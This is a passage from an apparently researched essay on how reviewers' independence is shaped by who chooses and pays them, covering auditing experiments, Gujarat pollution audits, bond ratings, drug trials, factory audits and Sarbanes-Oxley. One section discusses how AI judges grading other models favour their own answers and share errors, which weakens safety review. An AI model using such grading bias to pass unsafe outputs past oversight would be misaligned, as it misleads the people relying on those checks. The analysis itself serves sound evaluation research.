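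Experiments support parts of the theory better than the whole. A laboratory session lasts about an hour, so these experiments cannot show a four-year slide into fraud, and Moore, Tetlock and colleagues present the escalation as a hypothesis. A later test also did not support one of their proposed mechanisms. They suggested that auditors are especially easy to sway because approving someone else's figures feels less like lying than inventing them would. When Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman had some auditors produce their own valuation before judging the client's, the order made no difference.

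Their proposed remedy is to make reviewers answer to an audience whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they cannot guess. This gives reviewers a reason to look for flaws in their own reasoning, much as the students did when they listed the weaknesses in their case. An executive who has promised a launch date is a poor audience by this standard, because everyone knows which answer the executive wants.

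### Disclosure and sanctions

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than changing a reviewer's position, since the reviewer can keep both the client and the fee. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can backfire. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accuracy. Their advisers had better information but earned more if the participants' estimates were too high. Advisers exaggerated more when participants knew about this incentive. Those participants discounted the advice, but not enough, and earned less than participants who did not know about the conflict.

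Cain and colleagues offer two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who have warned their readers may feel morally free to exaggerate. They may also exaggerate more because they expect readers to discount what they say. But readers find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, even if they know it is unreliable.

The harm to readers is less certain than the 2005 experiment suggests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore followed it up with estimates of house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and a public record of replications lists Sunita Sah's 2019 replication as successful. But Sah, like Cain and his colleagues, found little or no evidence that disclosure made the people receiving the advice less accurate.

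Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, pointed out that the people in the coin experiment could neither walk away from an adviser nor punish one. Their own experiment, with 202 students, allowed both. An adviser knew that an asset's value lay between 26 and 50, so the honest estimate was 38. An investor knew only that it lay between 1 and 100. After reading the advice, the investor estimated the value and decided how much of 100 points to invest. A close estimate doubled the investment and a poor one halved it. The adviser earned a bonus equal to 40% of the investor's estimate if the investor invested anything.

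In some sessions the investor could also commit in advance to punishing bad advice. An investor who did so gave up 10 points after a loss, and the adviser lost 25 points if the advice was more than 10 away from the true value of 32.

| Condition | Average distance of advice from 38 | Average error in investor's estimate | Investor's average earnings, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no sanctions | 20 | 22 | 93 |
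| Sanctions only | 20 | 23 | 102 |
| Disclosure only | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Disclosure and sanctions | 10 | 14 | 134 |

Sanctions alone did not improve the advice, probably because investors who did not know about the conflict had no reason to suspect their adviser. With disclosure alone, advice was somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Disclosure did not backfire, perhaps because suspicious investors could now keep their money. Of them, 22% did so, compared with none without disclosure or sanctions. Combining disclosure with sanctions halved the bias.

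The threat of a fine seems to have deterred advisers more than the expected loss would justify. An adviser earned 8 points by raising an investor's estimate by 20. With disclosure, only 15% of investors committed to the 25-point fine, so a dishonest adviser lost less than 4 points on average. An adviser who knew these figures and cared only about money would have kept exaggerating. The advisers did not know them and may have overestimated investors' anger.

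The advisers in this experiment knew the honest answer and could choose to give a different one, so the result is little evidence about bias that people do not notice. The experimenters also knew the asset's true value, so they could identify bad advice with certainty. Church and Kuang acknowledge that a threat would be weaker where poor advice might just be bad luck.

Disclosure can also change which conflicts people accept. In three experiments where advisers could avoid a conflict of interest, Sah and Loewenstein found that requiring disclosure led some to avoid it, so that they had nothing to disclose. An AI evaluator who had to publicly disclose any job talks with a developer might likewise postpone them, though this depends on the evaluator having other prospects.

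*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes mixed results from disclosure laws in medicine. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug, both branded and generic. The 2012 federal law had little effect on drug companies' average payments to prescribers and led to higher payments to fewer doctors. Where state laws required public posting, payments fell for physicians who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. The rules may have discouraged people with minor conflicts of interest while leaving serious conflicts in place.

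### Auditors who answer to each other

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein concluded from the bargaining studies that it was "psychologically impossible" for auditors to stay objective under the existing arrangements. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, King (2000) thought this conclusion was too strong, because auditors have ties to their colleagues as well as to their clients.

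King paired 44 students playing managers with 44 playing auditors. In each round, the manager stole a small, medium or large share of an investor's money, and the auditor decided how much theft to expect. An auditor who expected little theft did a cheaper audit that was less likely to detect it. An auditor who trusted an honest manager earned about 22 points on average, but one who trusted the worst kind of manager lost about 4. The auditors learned what the managers had done only after 18 or 19 rounds.

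In half of the pairs, the manager had a chance to win the auditor over. The two first played five "get acquainted" rounds, in which the manager lost nothing by behaving well, and the manager could later send messages promising to steal as little as possible. Separately, half of the auditors became a group by wearing name tags, choosing a team name and working on a quiz together. They also knew that the experimenter would reveal who had run up the largest damages.

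| Setting | Rounds in which auditors trusted the manager | Rounds in which managers stole the most |
|---|---|---|
| Neither treatment | 42% | 46% |
| Friendly manager only | 68% | 62% |
| Auditor group only | 31% | 34% |
| Both | 48% | 51% |

Friendly contact made auditors much more trusting, and managers took advantage of that trust. When auditors belonged to a group, their trust fell nearly to its original level, even though their earnings did not change.

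King's experiment is good evidence against the word "impossible", but it does not directly contradict the bargaining studies. The auditors had no ambiguous file to interpret, so the experiment measured how easily a manager could win their confidence, not how they read evidence. There were only 11 pairs in each setting. King treated each round as a separate observation, and the same pattern appeared with weaker statistical significance when each person was counted once. The group treatment also combined companionship with the threat of embarrassment, and either could have produced the effect.

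King recommends that accounting firms build cohesive audit teams. That helps only if the team cares most about accuracy, since a close team whose members all want to keep the client could make matters worse. The result also gives little reason to rely on good intentions, because King's auditors became more careful after the experimenter changed their position by changing who was watching them. Embedded evaluators may work alone, as METR's first one did. For them, King's experiment suggests sending at least two people, or keeping a lone evaluator in close contact with colleagues outside.

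### Do professionals do better?

The participants in these experiments were mostly students who spent an hour on an unfamiliar task for a few dollars, so the results may not apply to professional auditors. Auditors have training, written standards and a reputation to protect, and they can be sued. Any of these might keep them honest.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman addressed part of the objection by testing 139 full-time auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, who had five years' experience on average. Nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five realistic cases for which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and the rest that they worked for an outside investor considering buying a stake in it. Those told they worked for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked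 for the investor. Their own valuations also favoured the company, though not significantly.

The difference in approvals is about 0.4 standard deviations, a third of the gap among the lay agents. Professional training might explain the smaller gap, but so might the task, because the auditors had no real client and no money at stake. The auditors' answers did not vary with years of experience.

The study could have understated the problem. Only one line of text created the conflict, and the participants had good reason to guard against bias. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice. They rejected nearly three-quarters of the accounts they saw. The study could also have overstated the problem, because it left out the main things that might restrain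 an auditor in practice. Nobody could sue the participants over a hypothetical case, and no colleague would check their work. The result is suggestive, since it rests on a single sample and a p-value of 0.037.

Other studies of professionals suggest similar biases. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman cite an earlier experiment in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their firm, which fits King's result. Babcock and colleagues mention signs of self-serving bias in experienced trial lawyers and in people who negotiate teachers' contracts. They doubt that experience removes the bias, since a lawyer who keeps losing can blame the judge. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students, describe earlier research in which lawyers representing a client tended to be overconfident and self-serving about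 what was fair.

Expertise alone may reduce the bias but probably does not remove it. Hypothetical cases cannot settle whether liability and reputation do better.

### AI models as judges

AI developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of them. In the launch example, a model might read all 200 responses and flag the dangerous ones. Researchers have found that many models give their own answers higher marks than they deserve, a bias called *self-preference*. An AI judge can therefore be biased even though it has no shares in the company and is not hoping for a job there.

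Bias towards a model's own answers is hard to measure because those answers may simply be better than another model's, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's score for its own answer with a "gold" judgement, which stands in for the answer's true quality. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8 out of 10 on average and a rival's answers 7, while the gold judgements are 7.6 and 7. Then 0.6 points of the gap reflect a real difference in quality, and the judge has inflated its own marks by 0.4. The rival's scores are needed to check that the judge isn't generous to everyone, since that would also put its own answers above the gold judgement.

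Models differ greatly in how they rate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared these self-ratings with ratings from other AI judges. Self-ratings ranged from 38% below the other judges' ratings to 90% above them on ArenaHard, a public benchmark, and from 21% below to 56% above on the paper's own dataset. Some models therefore rate themselves lower than other judges do, unlike the agents in the company sale, who on average favoured their client whether they acted for the buyer or the seller. Larger and more capable models often show stronger self-preference, so better models will not necessarily solve the problem.

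This range also allows opinion shopping among AI judges unless the developer has to name the judge before the tests begin or report the scores from every judge it tried.

This bias seems to come from familiarity more than from anything like loyalty. A model may assign higher probability to text in its own style and treat that as a sign of quality. *Beyond the Surface* reports that the bias depends on the style of the text and on the judge's post-training data, the examples used to refine a model after its initial training. If that is right, a model could also favour text from models trained on similar examples, such as an earlier version from the same company.

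Hiding the author's name, the usual remedy in human peer review, is unreliable. *UDA* describes earlier work in which large models favoured their own responses when the answers were anonymous and did so less when the real names were shown. Smaller models did the reverse. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports bias in both directions when answers are labelled as the judge's own or another model's. Removing the label removes its influence, but the judge may still recognise the answer's style.

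Using a judge from another developer is a more promising remedy, since the judge no longer grades its own writing. This would probably reduce self-preference in the narrow sense, but it may not make the judge independent. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and some also train on answers that other companies' models wrote. Two models could therefore both favour confident, well-organised prose, or miss the same dangerous detail because their training texts rarely explained it.

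Shared mistakes can weaken a second review more than people expect. If two judges each wrongly pass 10% of dangerous answers and their errors are unrelated, both will pass the same dangerous answer about 10 times in 1,000. If half of each judge's errors instead come from a gap in their shared training data, so that both wrongly pass the same 5% of dangerous answers, and the remaining errors are unrelated, both will pass about 53 in 1,000, even though each judge's own error rate is still 10%. A board that relied on agreement between two companies' models and assumed their errors were unrelated would then accept more than five times as many dangerous answers as it expected.

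Shared errors also affect the measurements, because a study that uses other AI judges as its standard, as *UDA* does for its range, cannot detect a preference that all of them have. Gold judgements avoid this only if they come from another source, such as human experts or tasks with a known answer. A developer could mix expert-marked answers into the test set, then count how many each AI judge gets wrong and check whether the judges fail on the same ones. This is easier than testing a human auditor, who would remember the case and might guess its purpose. But a developer who chooses the marked answers could pick ones that its preferred judge handles well.

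## Field evidence on who chooses and pays the reviewer

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with working pollution auditors, who had licences and income to lose. Together with the state's environmental regulator, they changed who chose and paid the auditors at some industrial plants and kept the old system at others. Separate teams then measured the pollution again.

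### Gujarat's old audit market

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The High Court responded by requiring yearly audits of plants that were likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler exhaust, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

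The rules had several safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification, and plants that filed no report could lose their water and electricity.

These safeguards did little, because hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, and those that admitted paying anything paid about $480 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. In the misreporting model, *q* was close to zero. Plants also shopped for opinions, so a reputation for leniency brought auditors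 business.

### The reform

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, and the other 240 stayed with the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges held certificates for a different class of plant, so they never competed with these auditors for work.

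In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter earned $800, and the least accurate quarter earned $700, so the average fee stayed at $900.

Random assignment and central payment reduce *B*, the benefit of pleasing the plant. Rechecks raise *q*, the chance of detection. If an auditor invents the readings for ten visits, and each visit independently has a 20% chance of a recheck, there is an 89% chance that a college will recheck at least one of them.

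Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

### Readings just under the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles. They placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted concentration. The colleges found only 19% of these plants in that range, and 59% above the limit. If plants had clustered below the limit because they cleaned up just enough to comply, the colleges would have found the same cluster.

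Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new system, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining that system. This is strong evidence for relying on a reviewer's position, because the firms changed their reports without any change in their general honesty or training. The evidence about individuals is weaker, because a firm could send different teams to different plants.

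Duflo and colleagues present the experiment partly as a test of Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein's claim that impartiality is psychologically impossible for auditors. The auditors' reports improved greatly when their incentives changed. But most of the false readings look like deliberate fabrication, so the experiment provides little information about auditors who sincerely misjudge ambiguous evidence. A pollution reading also has a true value that a second team can measure, and many professional judgements have no such value.

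### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A fall of that size would lower biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, by about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water gets no further treatment. The legal limit is 30 milligrams per litre. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the overall reduction in emissions at 28%.

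Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and more of it was in water pollution than in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 50% above it. Heavy polluters therefore had much more to fear from an honest report. Better auditing might have changed nothing if the regulator had ignored the reports.

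The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction was about half as large. They had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants also had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

### Which part of the reform worked?

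The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed to the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all of the parts. The sample was too small to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, or pass some of the money back to the plant. Without random assignment, a lenient auditor would still attract more clients. If the fee does not cover the cost of measuring, an auditor has a reason not to measure, whoever assigns the work.

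The accuracy pay is a partial exception, because it began only in the second year. Reported pollution at plants in the new system then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. It had been falling during the first year, probably because the plants were cleaning up. The timing suggests that the accuracy pay had an effect of its own. But the researchers had also just shown the auditors how the accuracy score worked, using their first-year readings, and the number of audit firms in the new system had risen from 18 to 27. Either change could have contributed to the jump.

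Tentative evidence also suggests that rechecks helped. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised rechecks were now possible there too.

### Whether the reform lasted

The regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission and introduced the changes only in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, according to J-PAL, and plants pay a fixed fee for their audits.

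As of 2019, the regulator had not introduced the on-site rechecks, so the statewide system lacked the part that had made fabrication risky. 3ie reports that officials were examining the audit reports instead, and suggests that limited staff, limited money or the influence of existing auditors might explain the delay. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives new measurements of accuracy under the statewide system, and the 80% improvement may not have lasted. Proposals to copy the design in AI evaluation could run into the same problem, since rechecks are expensive and easy to postpone.

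Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the reform, but neither had adopted one by 2019. India issued national rules in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing any project to which they have personal, financial or professional links. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India will also need repeat audits by regulators and pooled fees, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

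### Bond ratings after a change of payer

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid the two main American agencies for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between these dates to study the effect of the change.

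One study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bond market would not explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

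The main rival explanation is that issuers who pay an agency also give it more information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same changes at Moody's and S&P and finds that the more optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher future profits. Agencies that charged issuers also became better at predicting default relative to those that charged investors. If this explanation is right, some of S&P's earlier ratings were too low, and the increase made them more accurate.

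Jiang and colleagues' finding about which ratings rose fits a conflict of interest well, but it doesn't rule out that ratings rose because S&P had better information. Issuers with weaker credit may have had more to explain. S&P could also have both learned more about its clients and judged them more generously. A theory of friendly boards describes a similar trade-off, in which managers share more with directors who are less independent.

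Returning to investor-paid ratings would not necessarily remove the bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investor who was their client. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business, but argues that removing this incentive alone would not make ratings more accurate.

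### Drug and device studies

Drug and medical device companies pay for much of the research that tests their products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues last updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

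| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

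If half the other studies had favourable results on effectiveness, the first figure would mean that about 64% of industry-sponsored studies did. The evidence on harms is too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

The methodological flaws that reviewers normally check for do not explain the pattern. The industry-sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation and on reporting all their planned outcomes, and better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But sponsors can influence a study in ways that such checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several that the review team mentions, including how a study frames its question and the "spin" in its conclusions. For example, a company could compare its drug with a weak alternative in an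 otherwise excellent trial.

The main rival explanation is that companies pay for trials they expect to succeed. A company with good early data has a reason to fund a large trial, while a university might test a less promising drug because nobody else will. Industry-sponsored trials would then have better results even if every researcher were impartial.

Better drugs may not be the full explanation, because the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies agreed with their results at only 0.83 times the rate of other studies. They should improve the results, but they give researchers no reason to draw conclusions that the results do not support. However, this comparison rests on only six papers. The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence of bias "definitive", which seems too strong given the quality grades and the lack of random assignment.

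Newer data show a similar pattern among highly cited trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials and found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those with only industry funding, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. These figures do not measure the effect of independent funding, because the comparison group also had industry money and highly cited trials may be unusually successful.

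Besides paying for a trial, a sponsor may design it, choose the researchers, employ the people who analyse the results and influence what they publish. The medical evidence therefore shows what can happen when an interested party has several kinds of influence at once, but not how much payment alone matters.

### Factory auditors

Clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors certified that it met a respected standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard prohibited, trapped some of the victims.

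Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They counted violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages and fire safety, and compared audits of the same factory.

Audits recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, a drop from an average of about 6.5 to 5.9. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so the factories had little chance to shop for a lenient auditor. Of these studies, this one therefore comes closest to testing the effect of payment alone.

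People at the auditing company told Short and colleagues that a factory's violation record and rate of improvement did not drive a brand's decision to ask it to pay. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that brands asked factories to pay once their conditions had improved. Comparing each factory with itself also removes lasting differences between good and bad factories, though not changes that happened to coincide with a change of payer. Nobody rechecked the factories, so the study can show that auditors recorded fewer violations when factories paid, but not that they missed or concealed any.

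Who did the audit mattered about as much as who paid for it:

- Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations, even after the researchers accounted for how many audits the factory had already had.
- All-female teams recorded about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more.
- Teams whose best-trained member had taken seven more of the company's training courses recorded about one more violation per audit.

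The last result shows that structural independence cannot replace competence. The result for returning auditors is harder to interpret, because they may have become too friendly with the managers, or they may have kept looking for the same problems as last time and missed new ones. Rotating auditors would help in either case.

Human Rights Watch gives more direct evidence of pressure. Auditors described being asked to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones orally or in separate emails instead of in the report. The organization also cites a 2021 analysis of a supplier to 70 brands, which found that brands had made the factory pay the auditors in nearly half the cases.

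### Separating payment from selection

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the reviewer. Until 2011, mayors could appoint the auditors who checked their town's finances. Italy then began assigning auditors at random, at different times in different towns. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses this staggered timing to compare towns before and after the change.

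Random assignment broke the connections between mayors and their auditors. Towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments then improved, mainly because the towns increased their capacity to raise taxes. The improvement was largest where mayors had been most likely to influence their auditors before the reform, and it was also larger where the auditors had more expertise. The study measures the towns' finances, so it is only indirect evidence that the auditors reported more honestly.

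These studies suggest that payment and selection both matter. In the factory audits, payment seems to have a modest effect even when the payer has little say over who does the audit. The Italian reform suggests that selection also matters on its own. The improvement was largest in Gujarat, but payment and selection changed together there and rechecks were added, so their effects cannot be separated. The bond market evidence cannot separate them either, because Jiang and colleagues think issuers gained bargaining power over the rating agencies when they began paying them.

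The sizes of the payment and selection effects are still unknown. None of these studies varied the two separately and then checked the reviewers' findings against independent measurements. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a count of factory violations cannot be compared directly with a town's budget surplus.

The source of an auditor's pay may matter less than whether the audited plant controls who receives it and how much. If plants still chose their auditors, a central fund would not stop them from choosing lenient ones. Gujarat's plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they do not choose the auditor, so they can no longer reward a favourable report with a higher fee or another contract. They could still offer a bribe, and without rechecks the regulator would have little chance of noticing.

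## Audit committees and the record of company audits

Listed American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but in 2002 the law moved both decisions from managers to an audit committee of directors from outside management. This is a smaller change than Gujarat's, because the committee is still part of the company being audited.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using false accounting to hide debts and inflate profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting, so losing the client would have cost it about $1 million a week.

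Under DeAngelo's theory, a firm of Andersen's size should have reported the problems anyway, because it had so many other clients to lose. Andersen did lose them and collapsed in 2002, but that risk had not deterred the people who approved Enron's accounts. One likely reason is that Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who ran its audit than to the firm as a whole.

Enron's audit committee consisted entirely of outside directors, and its chairman was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. A US Senate subcommittee that investigated the board found that Andersen, Enron's auditor, had warned the audit committee in February 1999 that some of the company's accounting was high-risk and pushed limits. The directors did not ask for a second opinion. One of them had a consulting contract with Enron worth $72,000 a year.

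Outside directors and direct access to the auditor are not enough if the auditor approves the accounts despite its doubts and the directors accept that. But one failure cannot show how often committees prevent fraud, because frauds that directors stop early rarely make the news.

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, wrote to the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, to warn him about the company's accounting. Enron had its usual law firm investigate, even though the firm had worked on some of the transactions in question.

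The US Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* after a second large company, WorldCom, went bankrupt that July. The act became law on 30 July.

### What the law requires

Congress left much of the detail to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The SEC issued its rule, *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, in 2003. The current text appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as *Listing standards relating to audit committees*. Stock exchanges must give a company that breaks the rule a chance to fix the problem, and must refuse to list it if it does not.

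Every audit committee member must sit on the board and may not take any consulting or advisory fee from the company. The ban extends to fees paid to a member's spouse, or to a law firm or bank where the member is a partner. Members also may not control the company or work for it. A newly listed company can start with one independent member, but needs an independent majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year.

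These tests cover money and control but not friendship. Delaware's courts judge directors' independence case by case and have also considered personal ties. In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, a judge found that donations and personal ties involving the same university compromised directors' independence. The federal rule also lets committee members own shares, so they may still gain from flattering accounts.

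The committee appoints the audit firm, sets its fee, oversees its work and decides whether to keep it. The company must pay whatever the committee considers appropriate for the audit and for the committee's own lawyers, advisers and running costs. Managers therefore cannot end an awkward inquiry by cutting its budget. Shareholders may still vote on the choice of auditor, but the committee must make the nomination.

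The auditor reports directly to the audit committee. If the finance chief wants to count a $10 million sale in this year's profits and the auditor thinks it belongs in next year's, the committee has to resolve the disagreement. The New York Stock Exchange also requires committees to meet the auditor periodically without managers present.

The committee must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. Someone in Watkins's position could now write to the committee instead of the chief executive. The rule sets no standard for how thoroughly the committee must investigate, and it gives neither the employee nor the public a right to learn the outcome.

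Other sections of the Act deal with the auditor's remaining ties to the company.

| Section | Main requirement | Pressure on the auditor it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | An audit firm may not sell certain other services to a company it audits, including valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial information systems | Income from other work |
| 203 | The partner leading the audit and the partner reviewing it must hand over after five years | Long relationships with managers |
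| 206 | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year | Hope of a job with the client |
| 301 | An independent committee appoints, pays and oversees the auditor | Managers' control of the choice and the fee |

No comparable federal rule covers the safety committees of AI companies' boards.

### Independent committees and earnings management

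Researchers cannot see directly whether an auditor gave in to a client, so many study *earnings management* instead, which means using accounting choices to make profits look higher, lower or smoother. Much of it is legal, but the SEC considers it inappropriate.

The usual measure starts with accruals, the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash its operations brought in. Some accruals are normal. A growing company has sold goods that customers have not yet paid for, and a company with many factories deducts depreciation, which costs no cash that year. Researchers estimate the normal level from other companies in the same industry with an equation of this form:

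*accruals / assets = a × (1 / assets) + b × (change in sales / assets) + c × (plant and equipment / assets) + remainder*

The remainder is the company's *abnormal accruals*. Suppose a company with $1 billion of assets reports a profit of $80 million but took in $50 million of cash. Its accruals are 3% of its assets. If the equation predicts accruals of minus 2% for a company with its sales growth and equipment, its abnormal accruals are 5% of its assets, or $50 million. This is a reason for suspicion but does not prove manipulation, since the company may have had an unusual year.

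In *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, Klein (2002) applied this measure to large American companies and found smaller abnormal accruals where the audit committee was more independent. The working paper of the same title (Klein, 2000) covers 687 companies from the S&P 500 index in 1992 and 1993. Outside directors made up a majority of the audit committee at 87% of these companies and the whole committee at 43%.

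Abnormal accruals were larger at companies whose audit committees lacked a majority of outsiders, but they were no smaller at companies with fully independent committees than at the rest. The stock exchanges began requiring full independence in 1999, though they let a company appoint one member with ties to it in special circumstances. Congress later made full independence compulsory by removing that exception in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

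The result for majorities is fragile. It depends on comparing about 90 companies below the 50% threshold with everyone else, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant when Klein moved the threshold to 40% or 60% in a simple comparison. The published paper adds more persuasive evidence from changes over time. Companies that reduced the independence of their board or committee also had large increases in abnormal accruals.

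Financial expertise on an audit committee may matter more than moving from a mostly independent committee to a fully independent one. Agrawal and Chadha compared 159 companies that had to correct their published earnings with 159 similar companies that did not. Outsiders made up 94% of the average audit committee in both groups, so the study could hardly have detected an effect of independence. But only 15% of the companies with corrections had a committee member with a background in accounting or finance, compared with 33% of the others. In *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management*, Carcello, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2006) also associate financial expertise on the committee with less earnings management. DeAngelo's definition of audit quality would predict this, since a director must recognise a problem before reporting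 it. Even so, Sarbanes-Oxley only requires companies to disclose whether the committee has a financial expert and, if it does not, to explain why.

### Why companies with independent committees may differ

Before the law, companies largely chose how independent their committees would be, and honest managers may have been more willing to accept a strict one. Suppose that independent committees have no effect on misstatement, and that 2% of 100 well-run companies and 10% of 100 badly run ones misstate their accounts. If 80 of the well-run companies and 20 of the badly run ones choose an independent committee, 3.6% of the companies with such committees will misstate their accounts, compared with 8.4% of those without. The rate is less than half as high among companies with independent committees, but only because more of them are well run.

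The opposite error is also possible. A company in trouble might appoint independent directors to reassure investors, which would make a useful committee look harmful.

Researchers have tried several ways around this:

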